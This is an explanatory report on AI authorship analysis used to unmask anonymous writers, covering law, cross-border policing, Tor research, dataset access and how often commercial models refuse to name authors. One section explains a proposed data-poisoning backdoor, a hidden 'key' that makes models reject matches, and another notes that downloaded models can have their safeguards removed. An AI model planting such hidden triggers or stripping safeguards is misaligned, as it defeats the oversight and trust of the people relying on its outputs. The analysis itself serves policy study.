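The act doesn't cover intelligence agencies when they work exclusively on national security. A tool they share with police can still be high-risk, but the draft says the intelligence agencies don't have to follow the rules for users. The Whistleblower Directive also leaves national security to the member states. EU law therefore gives the least help to a civil servant who leaks classified material about surveillance, even though the agency looking for them has the most powerful tools.

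None of the duties for high-risk systems applied in December 2026. An amendment signed in July 2026, which EUR-Lex publishes, set the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The act's original bans, including the one on scraping faces |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in policing, employment and biometrics |
| 2 August 2030 | The final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already on the market |

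Police software that is on the market before December 2027 can run for more than two and a half years without meeting the new standards, unless its design changes significantly. Software for private employers that is on the market by then never has to meet them unless its design changes significantly.

The Commission's interpretation could change too. Its guidelines on high-risk systems aren't binding law, and it planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. Existing data protection rules apply in the meantime. Police in the EU follow the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) instead of the GDPR, which allows them to use biometric data to identify someone only when "strictly necessary". If writing style doesn't count as biometric data, they need only meet the ordinary standard of necessity.

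### Evidence and leads

When one side presents authorship analysis as evidence in a US federal court, the judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Since December 2023, the federal rules have explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

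Authorship experts have had mixed success in court. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey allowed an FBI agent to describe similarities between disputed writings and the defendant's known writing, but not to give an opinion on who wrote the disputed ones. A court might be more willing to admit a modern tool's conclusion about authorship if the developers had measured the tool's false positive rate on texts like those in the case.

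A lead doesn't have to meet this standard. Police can use a match to decide whom to watch or question, and they usually don't need a judge's permission to start looking at someone. To search a home in the United States, they need probable cause, which is far less than proof. In the Unabomber case, the FBI's application to search Ted Kaczynski's cabin included a comparison of the manifesto with his earlier writing. Agents found bomb parts and a copy of the manifesto there. His lawyers challenged the search and lost. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998, so no jury had to decide whether the language analysis was reliable.

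His lawyers could at least see that the FBI had compared the texts, but defendants don't always learn how a case began. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to conceal how some investigations began and to recreate the trail from other sources, a practice known as parallel construction. The unit's tips came from wiretaps, informants and phone records, not stylometry, but police could hide a style match in the same way.

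The Commission's draft guidelines also distinguish leads from evidence. AI systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence for the police are high-risk. That category doesn't include systems that search collected material for similarities, for example by matching the marks on a bullet to a database. A vendor could describe an authorship search as a similarity search, and the profiling category would then be the main reason to treat it as high-risk.

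People whom the police investigate and clear are the least likely to find out that a tool matched them to a text. The Law Enforcement Directive gives them a right to ask what data the police hold, but member states can restrict this right to protect an investigation, and few people would think to ask. A defendant can demand an explanation in court, but someone who lost a security clearance or had a phone seized at a border may never know there was a match to challenge.

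Most American workers are employed "at will", so a company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason or evidence, and a worker who suspects retaliation has to find proof of it. Most EU countries require a valid reason for dismissal, and a labour court can ask for it. A company that dismissed someone because their writing style matched an anonymous text would then have to defend the match or give another reason.

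## Why does policing across borders make the balance harder to judge?

Laws on whistleblowing, privacy and free speech differ from country to country, but a single forum can have users in many of them. Imagine a forum about online privacy, reachable only through Tor. Its server is in Germany, and the two volunteers who run it live in Canada. Dutch police believe that someone on the forum is selling drugs to buyers in the Netherlands, so they use authorship verification software to compare every account's posts with signed writing elsewhere on the internet. The software finds three matches, all correct.

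| User | Home | What the user did | Legal position at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Spain | Posted drugs to Dutch buyers | A crime, as it is in the Netherlands |
| Nurse | Sweden | Told a newspaper about dangerous understaffing at a public hospital | The constitution generally forbids public authorities to search for a newspaper's source |
| Student | Thailand | Mocked the king | A crime that carries 3 to 15 years in prison |

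The Dutch police want to identify the seller and have no use for the other two names. Thai police could run the same comparison to identify the student. A test that counts correct matches would record three successes in either case, so it can't measure how much good the tool does.

### Who may investigate when the location is unknown?

A country can prosecute people abroad who sell drugs to its residents, but its police normally need permission to investigate in another country. To search the flat of a seller in Spain, for example, Dutch police would ask the Spanish authorities. If Tor hides the seller's location, they don't know which country to ask.

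Police have sometimes found suspects who hide their location by tricking them into downloading software that sends back the computer's real location. Ghappour, in *Searching Places Unknown*, warned in 2017 that such hacking would inevitably reach computers in other countries and conflict with international law. He feared that it would violate those countries' sovereignty and expose American officials to prosecution abroad. Something similar had happened in 2002, when Russia charged FBI agents who had used a suspect's password to enter his account on a Russian server. Ghappour also objected that US law left the decision to ordinary investigators, since the warrant requirement doesn't cover computers abroad.

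Since December 2016, US federal rules have allowed a judge to approve a remote search when a suspect has used technology to hide a computer's location. The rules determine which American judge can sign the warrant, but if the computer is abroad, the warrant doesn't mean the other country has consented to the search.

In *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web*, law professors Kerr and Murphy disputed Ghappour's account of the danger, pointing out that he gave no example of a dark web hacking operation that had damaged relations between countries. The FBI searched over a thousand computers in many countries in its operation against Playpen, a child abuse site with more than 100,000 accounts, and Kerr and Murphy knew of no government that had objected. Australian police hacked visitors to another abuse site, The Love Zone, including some in the United States, and American prosecutors used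 the results to bring charges. Iceland copied the Silk Road server and gave the copy to the FBI.

Kerr and Murphy also thought the traditional rule on consent made little sense here, because if police needed permission before finding out where a suspect was, no country could begin an investigation even if every country wanted one. They doubted that junior agents acted alone, because investigators who don't know a computer's location must get a warrant in case it is in the United States. An FBI agent had also testified that several levels of management discussed the Playpen operation.

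Kerr and Murphy's evidence is convincing for the crimes they discuss, which nearly every country punishes. But they acknowledged in a footnote that hacking would be much more likely to provoke opposition if the conduct under investigation was not a crime everywhere the search took place. Cooperation against child abuse sites is therefore little evidence of how Sweden would react if another country hacked the nurse's laptop.

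European law gives the suspect's country some say. In a 2024 case about EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that French police had infiltrated, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that police who intercept data from devices in another member state must notify that state, which can object if its own law wouldn't allow the interception.

Authorship analysis avoids most of this dispute because it doesn't involve entering anyone's device. Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lets police in member countries use publicly available data wherever it is stored. The treaty's committee says in its guidance that this includes data on sites where any member of the public can register. The Dutch police could copy and compare the forum's posts without telling Germany, Canada or the countries where the users live. Ghappour's concern about sovereignty, which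 is a reason for restraint in hacking, therefore gives the student almost no protection against stylometry.

Borders become an obstacle again when police want to act on a match. Manolache and colleagues warned in the VeriDark paper that the dark web's spread across jurisdictions could impede law enforcement. If the seller were a Russian citizen living in Russia, the Dutch police might know his name and still be unable to arrest him, because Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. They could warn buyers or wait for him to travel, but the match would be less useful to them. Thai police, however, need no other country's help to arrest a student in Bangkok. An estimate of the benefit therefore has to allow for offenders whom police can identify but not arrest, whereas a government that wants to punish its own critics can often arrest them at home.

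### Do the benefits and harms fall on the same people?

Research on Tor gives some indication of who gains from anonymity and who suffers from it. People can use Tor to visit ordinary websites or hidden services (also called onion services), which exist only inside the network. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) compared these two uses across countries.

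The researchers collected data at entry nodes, the first relays that Tor users connect to. An entry node receives a user's internet address, which usually indicates a country, but not the name of the site the user wants. They could therefore estimate how many people went to hidden services, but not what they did there. They treated visits to hidden services as a sign of potentially harmful use and visits to ordinary websites as a sign of beneficial use. According to Wells, in *Who commits crime on Tor?*, the sample covered about 1% of Tor users between December 2018 and August 2019.

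The researchers grouped countries by the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political rights and civil liberties.

| Countries | Average share of Tor users going to hidden services |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.8% |
| Partly free | 6.7% |
| Not free | 4.8% |
| All | 6.7% |

The share was about 1.6 times as high in free countries as in unfree ones. But in every group, more than nine in ten people used Tor to visit ordinary websites.

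These are averages over countries and days, so a country with few users counts as much as one with many. Suppose 5% of 100,000 users in one country go to hidden services, and 15% of 100 users do so in another. The average of the two countries is 10%, but only about 5% of all the users did so. This matters because some small free countries, such as Liechtenstein and New Zealand, have unusually high shares among very few users, as Lindner explains in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* But Lindner also found the pattern among countries with many Tor users, with somewhat higher shares in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands than in Iran, Russia and China.

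The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, replied in 2020 that the study was wrong to treat all hidden services as illicit and all ordinary websites as legitimate. It pointed out that Facebook, the *New York Times* and the BBC ran onion versions of their sites, and complained that the copy of the paper it received didn't describe the method in enough detail to check. More than 60 organisations and individuals had joined a campaign to promote onion services, according to the project's earlier post *End of #MoreOnionsPorFavor campaign*. One was the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which wanted to reach people in countries that censor the news.

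The objection is especially relevant to whistleblowers. Many newspapers receive leaks through SecureDrop, which can be reached only through Tor, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. If the Swedish nurse used it to contact her newspaper, the study would have classified her visit as potentially harmful.

Lindner accepts that some hidden services are harmless, but argues that most of their traffic goes to harmful content. Kerr and Murphy cite a 2014 study in which over 80% of visits to dark web sites were to sites concerning paedophilia. Visit counts can include police officers and automated programs, so they aren't a direct measure of the number of offenders.

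Misclassification by itself also doesn't explain the difference between free and unfree countries. If half of the visitors to hidden services in every country had harmless reasons, the shares of potentially harmful users would fall to 3.9% and 2.4%, and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would change only if the proportion of harmless visitors differed between countries, which it might, because readers in censored countries have more reason to use a newspaper's onion site. In that case, the real difference would be larger than the study's estimate.

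A sample of ordinary entry nodes would also probably miss many users in countries that block Tor, because the blocking forces them to connect through bridges, which are unlisted entry points. A share of users doesn't measure harm either, since someone who buys a little cannabis counts as much as someone who distributes images of child abuse. The user's country also doesn't show where the victim lives. An article in Lawfare argues that hidden services bring illegal content into all communities because the internet has no physical boundaries.

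Jardine and colleagues nevertheless give a reason to suspect that Tor's benefits and harms often fall on different people. Authorship tools may reverse the pattern, with more of the benefits in free countries and more of the harms in unfree ones. The Dutch public could gain from the arrest of drug sellers, while the spread of the same software puts people in Thailand at risk. A Dutch parliament that considered only its own residents would count most of the gains and miss much of the harm. There are exceptions, since the nurse lives in a free country and people in unfree countries also need protection from fraud and violent crime. No study has measured how many people in each kind of country authorship tools have helped or harmed.

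### How a match leads to records

Tor leaves the forum's operators with little information about their users. A style match can help police connect a Tor account to an ordinary email or social media account, whose provider may hold a name, a phone number and payment details. Police then need a way to get those records from another country.

Police traditionally get evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect it under the second country's law. This can take months. Some newer agreements let police send orders directly to a company abroad.

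| Instrument | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Sets common cybercrime offences and rules for sharing electronic evidence | In force, with 82 parties in June 2026 |
| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Allows direct requests for subscriber details and faster help in emergencies | Open for signature since 2022; takes effect after five ratifications, and only Japan and Serbia had ratified by mid-2025 |
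| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Provides for sharing evidence of a wide range of serious crimes | Not in force; 95 signatures by October 2026, but it needs 40 ratifications |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Lets authorities in most EU countries order data directly from service providers in others | Has applied since 18 August 2026 |
| US CLOUD Act agreements | Let approved countries order data directly from American companies, and give the US similar access in return | In force with the UK since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024 |

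The number of parties to the Budapest Convention comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that the UN treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The figure of 95 signatures comes from a Russian official quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam in *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), but it fits the official records. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* logged no new ratifications between mid-May and the end of September 2026, but 20 new signatures, including those of Germany, Canada, India and the Netherlands. It also lists ratifications by Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April.

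Under the EU regulation, the protection depends on what police ask for. Suppose the seller's email provider is in Ireland. The Dutch police need a judge's order to read his messages, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. They must also notify the Irish authorities, unless the offence and the suspect's home are both in the Netherlands. Ireland can refuse the order on grounds such as press freedom or a clear breach of fundamental rights.

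If the police want only the data that identifies him, a prosecutor can issue the order for any criminal offence and doesn't have to notify Ireland. That makes sense for a drug seller, because a name reveals less than the contents of a mailbox, but a journalist's source needs to keep their name secret. The provider is supposed to warn both countries if an order appears to interfere with press freedom, but an email company usually doesn't know that a customer has spoken to a newspaper.

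The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows agreements only with countries that meet standards on human rights and privacy. Those countries' orders must concern serious crimes, must not infringe freedom of speech, and can't target Americans or anyone in the United States. Thailand has no such agreement, so Thai police can't use this route to find the student.

A government may not need an international agreement to get user data if the company has an office within its reach. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a US-based website his notes on official instructions to the press about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary gave the authorities information about the account, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for revealing state secrets. The investigators had an email account to ask about, but when a text carries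 no address, an authorship match could provide that starting point.

### When a country can refuse

Many requests depend on dual criminality, the requirement that the act be a crime in both the requesting and receiving countries. Selling drugs easily meets this requirement, but the nurse's conversation with a newspaper probably doesn't, because the Swedish constitution protects it.

The student's case is harder because countries usually compare the conduct, not the names of the offences, and Germany punishes public insults with up to two years in prison. When requesting the forum's server records, Thailand could therefore describe the student's posts as something German law also forbids. A German authority would probably still consider the severity of the Thai sentence and the political nature of the case. If the server were in a country that also imprisoned people for criticising its rulers,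 dual criminality might not protect the student at all.

The UN treaty lets a country refuse assistance when the alleged conduct isn't a crime in both countries, but doesn't require it to. A country also doesn't have to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. These safeguards work only if the authority that receives the request recognises the problem. A government can describe a critic as a fraudster or an extremist, and it has no reason to mention that it found the critic through an unreliable style match.

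Interpol, which passes information and requests between its member countries' police forces, has a stricter rule. Article 3 of its constitution forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. Interpol has used this rule to reject requests, including Russia's attempts to locate the investor and campaigner Bill Browder.

But checks can fail or come too late. In November 2018 Thai police detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, after Bahrain obtained an Interpol notice for his arrest. Interpol soon cancelled the notice because its policy didn't allow a recognised refugee's home country to request one, but Thailand held him until February 2019. Governments can also exchange names outside Interpol, where this policy doesn't apply.

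### The dispute over the UN treaty

Supporters of the UN Convention against Cybercrime argue that online crime affects every country, but older treaties leave many out. Ghada Waly, then head of the UN's drugs and crime office, called it "a vital tool to fight back together", according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. Poorer countries also hope for training and technical help. GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, thinks the interest reflects real opportunities to improve cooperation and build expertise. Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and several of their adversaries were among the countries that signed in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States didn't sign then but left the possibility open.

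Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected mainly to the treaty's scope. The treaty requires countries to outlaw fairly specific acts, such as hacking, online fraud and the distribution of child abuse images. But its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Thailand's law against insulting the king meets that test, as does Russia's law against spreading "false information" about its armed forces. Thailand has signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

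According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia initiated the treaty and sought provisions on extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but negotiators didn't include them. Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament for ratification, with reservations, by the end of 2026.

Supporters of the treaty can point to its human rights clause, which says that nothing in the treaty permits suppressing free expression, association or belief. The clause gives a country a good reason to refuse an abusive request, but can't force it to. Vietnam, one of the first countries to ratify the treaty, declared that it wasn't bound by the provision that allows disputes about the treaty to go to the International Court of Justice.

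Outside scrutiny is also uncertain. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how civil society groups could take part in future meetings. One proposal would limit mentions of the situation in particular countries. A human rights group might then be able to discuss the abuse of evidence requests in general, but not a particular government's use of one to find a dissident.

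A further UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls it "another opening for Russia’s information control agenda". Under the original treaty, members can consider adopting a protocol only once at least 60 countries have joined, so any expansion is some way off.

The treaty makes little difference to the student if Thai police can find everything they need in Thailand. It matters more if the evidence is on a foreign server or the critic has fled abroad. Democracies that examine requests carefully can refuse to help, so the greatest danger probably comes from cooperation between governments that both punish dissent.

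### Can export rules stop the software?

The EU restricts some exports of surveillance technology under its Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821). The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as products "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Exporting a product that isn't on the EU's control list requires a licence if the authorities say the product may contribute to internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it to the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

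A system sold to a foreign police force to identify anonymous critics could fit this description, because it analyses data from the internet without the writers' knowledge. A general stylometry package for literary scholars can make the same comparison, but it would be much harder to classify as "specially designed" for surveillance. General chatbots also fit the definition poorly, because they have many other uses.

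Export rules can affect a company that sells, installs and maintains a system. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers connected with FinFisher, which had sold spyware, over an alleged unlicensed export to Turkey. Investigators can examine such a company's contracts, payments and known customers.

The regulation may not cover free software. It counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so free downloads aren't automatically exempt. But its controls on listed items generally exclude software already in the public domain, and it is unclear how far the rules on unlisted surveillance products apply to code that anyone can download. A researcher who posts code publicly usually has no particular buyer and no specific warning of how a foreign agency will use it.

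A foreign agency could also build its own tool from published research. VeriDark needed only modest computing power, and an agency could train a similar model on its own collection of forum posts. It could instead download an open model from a country outside the EU, such as DeepSeek's from China. Export controls might keep a government from getting a polished product and expert support, which could matter to a police force with few programmers, but they can't remove the method from countries that already have it.

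### Undercover officers and the hidden key

The software can also expose people trying to catch criminals. VeriDark warns that authorship tools might identify undercover officers and white-hat researchers, who study criminal sites or security flaws for legitimate reasons. A Canadian researcher who joined the forum to track stolen data might look to the Dutch police like one of its criminals. A criminal group running the same software could link an officer's undercover account to old posts in the officer's own name.

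Police in Queensland found the administrator of the Love Zone partly through his unusual greeting, "hiyas", which he also used elsewhere online. After arresting him in 2014, they took over his account and ran the site for months, copying the greeting so that members wouldn't notice the change. An authorship tool might have helped police find him sooner, but it might also have helped the site's members detect that somebody else had started writing his messages.

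Undercover work could introduce errors into the data used to train these tools. In 2013 a US Homeland Security agent took over the account of a Silk Road moderator called Cirrus and kept posting under that name. VeriDark's data comes from archives of the same forum, so posts by the agent and the original moderator may be labelled as one author's, as happens with other shared accounts.

As a possible remedy, Manolache and colleagues suggested that officers could put a hidden "key" in their writing so that agencies' tools would ignore them. The technique would be similar to data poisoning, which adds specially chosen examples to a model's training data to change its behaviour. The developers would add a particular pattern to some of the training texts and label every pair containing it "different authors". The model would then learn to reject a match whenever the pattern appeared, even if the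 officer's style was obvious. The researchers offered this only as an idea for future research and didn't test it.

The pattern would have to be rare enough that ordinary writers didn't produce it by accident. If it occurred by chance in one post in 10,000, about 100 posts on a forum with a million would wrongly escape detection. It would also have to seem natural, or other users would notice it. It would work only with models trained to recognise it. Criminals could use a model without the exception, and so could any police force outside the scheme. Posts the officer wrote before the key existed would remain as easy to match as before.

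Sharing creates a bigger difficulty. If only the Dutch police have the key, Spanish and American tools will still flag Dutch officers. If every agency has it, the secret depends on the least careful of them. With n agencies, and a chance p that any one of them leaks the key in a year, the chance of at least one leak within t years is:

$$P(\text{leak})=1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

If each of 50 agencies has a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 39% in one year and 92% in five, assuming that leaks are independent. Agencies could replace the key regularly, but posts containing the old one would remain in other people's archives.

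If the key leaked, drug sellers could add it to their own posts and escape the police software. The consequences for officers would be worse. The key is meant to hide them from friendly agencies, but anyone who knew the pattern could search old posts for it and compile a list of undercover accounts. A hostile intelligence agency that belonged to the scheme could do this without a leak, and it would have every reason to keep the search secret.

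Cryptography could solve part of this. A digital signature is a mark that one person can create and others can check but not forge, so if an agency could only check signatures, a leak from it wouldn't let criminals make valid ones. But any agency able to check the marks could still use them to find officers. Even someone who could only submit texts to the tool might become suspicious if it repeatedly classified obviously similar posts as the work of different authors.

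A key would also protect corrupt officers. Carl Force, an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, worked undercover in the Silk Road investigation as "Nob". He used other pseudonyms to sell information about the investigation to the site's operator and to try to extort money from him. A court sentenced Force to six and a half years in prison in 2015. An authorship comparison might have linked his authorised account to his secret ones, but if his posts had contained a key, the police tool would have ignored the match.

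It would be safer not to alter the officers' writing. Police forces already use confidential registers to avoid interfering with one another's operations. An investigator who found a match could consult such a register about whether to proceed before contacting the suspect's employer or another government. This wouldn't leave a permanent mark in public posts, but the register would still be a valuable target for spies, and agencies would have to decide which countries to trust with it. It wouldn't cover the Canadian researcher unless a police force had agreed to vouch for them, and it wouldn't cover the nurse or the student, who can't register with the authorities without giving up the anonymity they need.

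## Do access limits and model refusals keep these tools from being misused?

People who can't register with the authorities depend on others to limit how these tools are used. Researchers can restrict their data or withhold their code, AI companies can make their models refuse to name authors, and agencies can limit who runs a search. Most of these measures stop careless or law-abiding people more reliably than a determined government or employer.

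### VeriDark's access rules

Manolache and colleagues keep their data on Zenodo, a site where researchers share datasets. In late 2025 the page for the *VeriDark SilkRoad1 Authorship Verification Dataset* (2022) still listed the files as restricted. According to the *Appendix for 'VeriDark'*, applicants for access must give their name, affiliation, job title and email address, describe what they want the data for, and promise to use it ethically. The team recommends an institutional email address but doesn't require one.

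Applicants for access to VeriDark agree not to build algorithms that expose reporters, leakers, whistleblowers or dissidents, unmask undercover officers, or help anyone discriminate. They also agree not to build anything that "could aid criminals to evade law enforcement". Using VeriDark to build a better identification tool for the police would not break these rules, but using it to build a tool that disguises a whistleblower's writing might, because the same tool could disguise a drug seller's.

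The form will deter people who are unwilling to give their name or to lie in writing, and it leaves a record to consult if an approved user later causes harm. But a stated purpose is hard to verify. An academic who applies to study authorship verification may be telling the truth and still pass the results to a security service. No known public record shows how many applications the team has refused, or whether anyone checks what approved users do.

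VeriDark's Creative Commons licence (CC-BY-4.0) makes access even harder to control, because it lets people share and adapt the data for any purpose if they credit its creators. The team asks users not to pass the data on without its consent, but anyone who receives a copy from an approved user has made no promise to the team.

A trained model is easier to pass on than the data. A standard BERT model takes up less than half a gigabyte, and whoever receives a copy doesn't have to fill in the application form. The code is also public, and the project's GitHub page, bit-ml's *VeriDark Authorship Benchmark*, links to it.

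An applicant who is turned away can also go to the original source, the *Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)*, which Gwern Branwen, Nicolas Christin and colleagues released in July 2015, seven years before VeriDark. It covers about 89 markets and more than 37 forums, including the Silk Road and Agora forums. Anyone can use it for any research, and its suggested uses include stylometry and deanonymisation.

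Manolache and colleagues replaced usernames with numbers and deleted encryption keys, but they acknowledge in their appendix that third parties could recover both from the public archives. They therefore withheld the software that turned the archives into VeriDark. An outsider could write a replacement with some programming time, so the restriction mainly withholds cleaned and labelled text pairs that people could make themselves.

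Using only defunct forums avoids disrupting live conversations, but the people who wrote the posts are still alive. The posts date from 2011 to 2015, and verification gets much less accurate when texts are nine or ten years apart, so the age of the posts may now protect the writers more than the application form does.

People can ask the team to delete posts that contain personal or sensitive information. Few are likely to, because the team didn't tell the writers it was using their posts. Anyone who asks also risks linking themselves to a drug forum. Deleting a post doesn't affect older versions of the data on Zenodo, downloaded copies, trained models or the original archives.

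The team discussed the ethics with Bitdefender's security staff but did no formal ethics review or data protection impact analysis. A formal review might have revealed the conflict between the licence and the request not to share.

The Language Bank of Finland sets stricter rules for its *Finnish Dark Web Marketplace Corpus (findarc)*, which contains about 3.1 million messages posted on the Torilauta forum between 2017 and 2020. Whoever receives the data becomes its controller under the GDPR, and so takes on legal duties towards the people in it. Applicants must also supply a project title that the general public can understand and a link to a privacy notice, and the Language Bank publishes both.

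Publishing the projects lets outsiders ask questions about them, which VeriDark's private forms don't allow. Publication also gives a university a good reason to use the posts responsibly. A secret police force would not apply for access, and would have to get the posts some other way.

### What researchers publish and what they withhold

Lermen and colleagues described their method in general terms but withheld the agent, its prompts, the code and the processed data. They did not test the method on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. They did try to identify the scientists in interviews published by Anthropic, but they did not name any of them and noted that an earlier researcher had already done the same.

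Desai and colleagues published more of their method, including much of the wording of their questions, but no predictions about individual authors. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about the findings before publication.

The researchers also had to keep their test from exposing the ICML reviewers. They sent the AI companies each confidential review without the reviewer's name, but found that the text alone was often enough to identify the reviewer. Contractual protections mattered more. The researchers used paid services whose terms rule out training on customers' texts, and ran DeepSeek's model only with hosts that promised to keep no data.

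Both teams argued for publishing because the models were already on sale and most people who write anonymously don't know what the models can do. Withholding their findings, they said, would leave those people exposed and give companies less reason to act. Lermen conceded that even an approximate description might speed up misuse. Someone trying to identify an anonymous writer can learn from these papers which models do best and when to trust an answer.

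The case for publishing the work by Desai and colleagues seems convincing. Kelsey Piper had shown months earlier that a model could name a writer from a short passage, so the paper mainly added measurements. Bloggers and academics need those measurements to judge their risk.

Withholding Lermen's agent made more sense, because rebuilding it would take real work. That may not delay misuse for long now that AI models write much of the world's software. Withholding the agent also makes it hard for other researchers to check the results or test defences against the same system.

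### When models refuse

AI companies have more direct control than researchers, because they can make a model refuse to name anyone. In the main tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but for fewer than 2% of the texts. That figure includes requests that Anthropic's systems blocked.

How often Fable 5.2 answered depended heavily on the product. It gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments (1.1%) in the main tests, but gave no answer for 323 of them (26%) in another Anthropic product. The researchers then ran 500 Reddit comments and 500 published peer reviews through both products with the same instructions.

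| Texts | Product | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Used in the main tests | 181 | 299 | 20 |
| Reddit comments | The other product | 145 | 146 | 209 |
| Peer reviews | Used in the main tests | 134 | 308 | 58 |
| Peer reviews | The other product | 97 | 87 | 316 |

The second product gave about half as many wrong names as the first for the Reddit comments, but only a fifth fewer right ones. The pattern was similar for the reviews. Some of this may be chance variation between runs, and the samples contained an unusually large share of writers about whom Fable 5.2 had a lot of information. But the refusals seem to have filtered out doubtful answers more than they protected anonymous writers.

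The model's stated reasons fit this. Of its 199 written refusals on the Reddit comments in the second product, 185 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person and 42 mentioned privacy. Concern about misidentification protects innocent suspects, but a whistleblower is in danger when the identification is correct. If models become more confident in their answers, this reason for refusing may also weaken.

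Desai and colleagues argue that the difference between the products shows companies could make their models refuse more often. That would give anonymous writers some protection today, because DeepSeek's downloadable model was far worse than Fable 5.2 at naming the ICML reviewers. A searcher who couldn't use the best commercial models would be much less likely to identify a writer.

Refusals would be less effective against a searcher who already has a suspect's emails, because older stylometry programs can be used instead to compare them with an anonymous text. Lermen and colleagues were also pessimistic about blocking searches based on personal details, since most of the work is summarising, searching and ranking, which look like ordinary requests. People who run a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, and no company monitors how they use it.

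### A scholar's question and a persecutor's

A historian with an unsigned pamphlet and a security officer with a dissident's blog post can both ask a model who wrote the text. The model has only the text and what the user says about it, so it may be unable to tell the two users apart if the officer claims to be a historian or the historian gives no reason for asking.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 such requests come from people who want to punish the author. A safeguard that refuses 80% of those requests and 10% of the others would stop eight persecutors and turn away 99 legitimate users. The figures are invented, but if persecutors are rare and hard to recognise, most of the people any safeguard refuses will be legitimate users.

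Wrongly refusing a request can do less harm than wrongly answering one. A historian who gets no answer can consult an archive, but a dissident whom the model names may go to prison. Accepting many needless refusals to prevent one arrest can therefore be reasonable, provided the persecutor has no equally good tool elsewhere.

Access limits and refusals would do more than delay some legitimate users. Someone who receives anonymous threats may want to know whether a former partner wrote them. An editor may want to check whether a letter attributed to a famous person is genuine, and an asylum seeker may need to prove authorship. People who write anonymously also have good reason to test whether a model can recognise them, as Piper did.

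A company could restrict its model and still allow many of these uses. Users could discuss authors who died long ago, or compare styles without being given a name. People testing their own drafts could get a rating of how recognisable the text is, without the model's guess at the author. A persecutor would learn little from the rating. Verification is harder to restrict this way, because an employer with one suspect needs only a "yes".

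### What the companies' policies forbid

The companies' written policies cover surveillance in broad terms.

| Policy | What it restricted | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Educational, scientific, documentary or artistic uses, and uses whose public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring | Back-office and analytical work for police; separate terms for selected government agencies |
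| OpenAI, October 2025 | Monitoring or profiling people, or gathering their private information, without authorisation | National security and intelligence uses that OpenAI has reviewed and approved |

An attempt to unmask a dissident would probably break all three policies. They apply less clearly to a company that asks who wrote a leaked memo, since it might argue that it is investigating a breach of contract and that its staff agreed to monitoring. OpenAI's policy also forbade automating high-stakes decisions about employment or law enforcement without human review, but a manager who reads the model's answer before firing someone could claim that this counts as review.

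Exceptions to these limits matter because governments are among the most dangerous of those trying to identify anonymous writers. Since 2024, Anthropic has agreed to let some government agencies use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. This work can expose a hostile state's covert propaganda, but outsiders can't see how an agency uses the models.

Companies enforce these policies with automated checks, human investigations and account bans. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning the accounts of people who had used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for software that was supposed to monitor social media for protests against China and report to the Chinese authorities. The software itself seemed to run on other companies' models, including a version of Meta's downloadable Llama, so the bans cut off these users' access to ChatGPT but didn't shut down the monitoring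 system.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported further bans. One banned user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, had asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account that criticised that government. OpenAI said the model had returned only public information. These cases show that the company catches some users, but not what share it misses. OpenAI also bans users only after they have asked their questions, and a single correct answer may be enough to identify someone.

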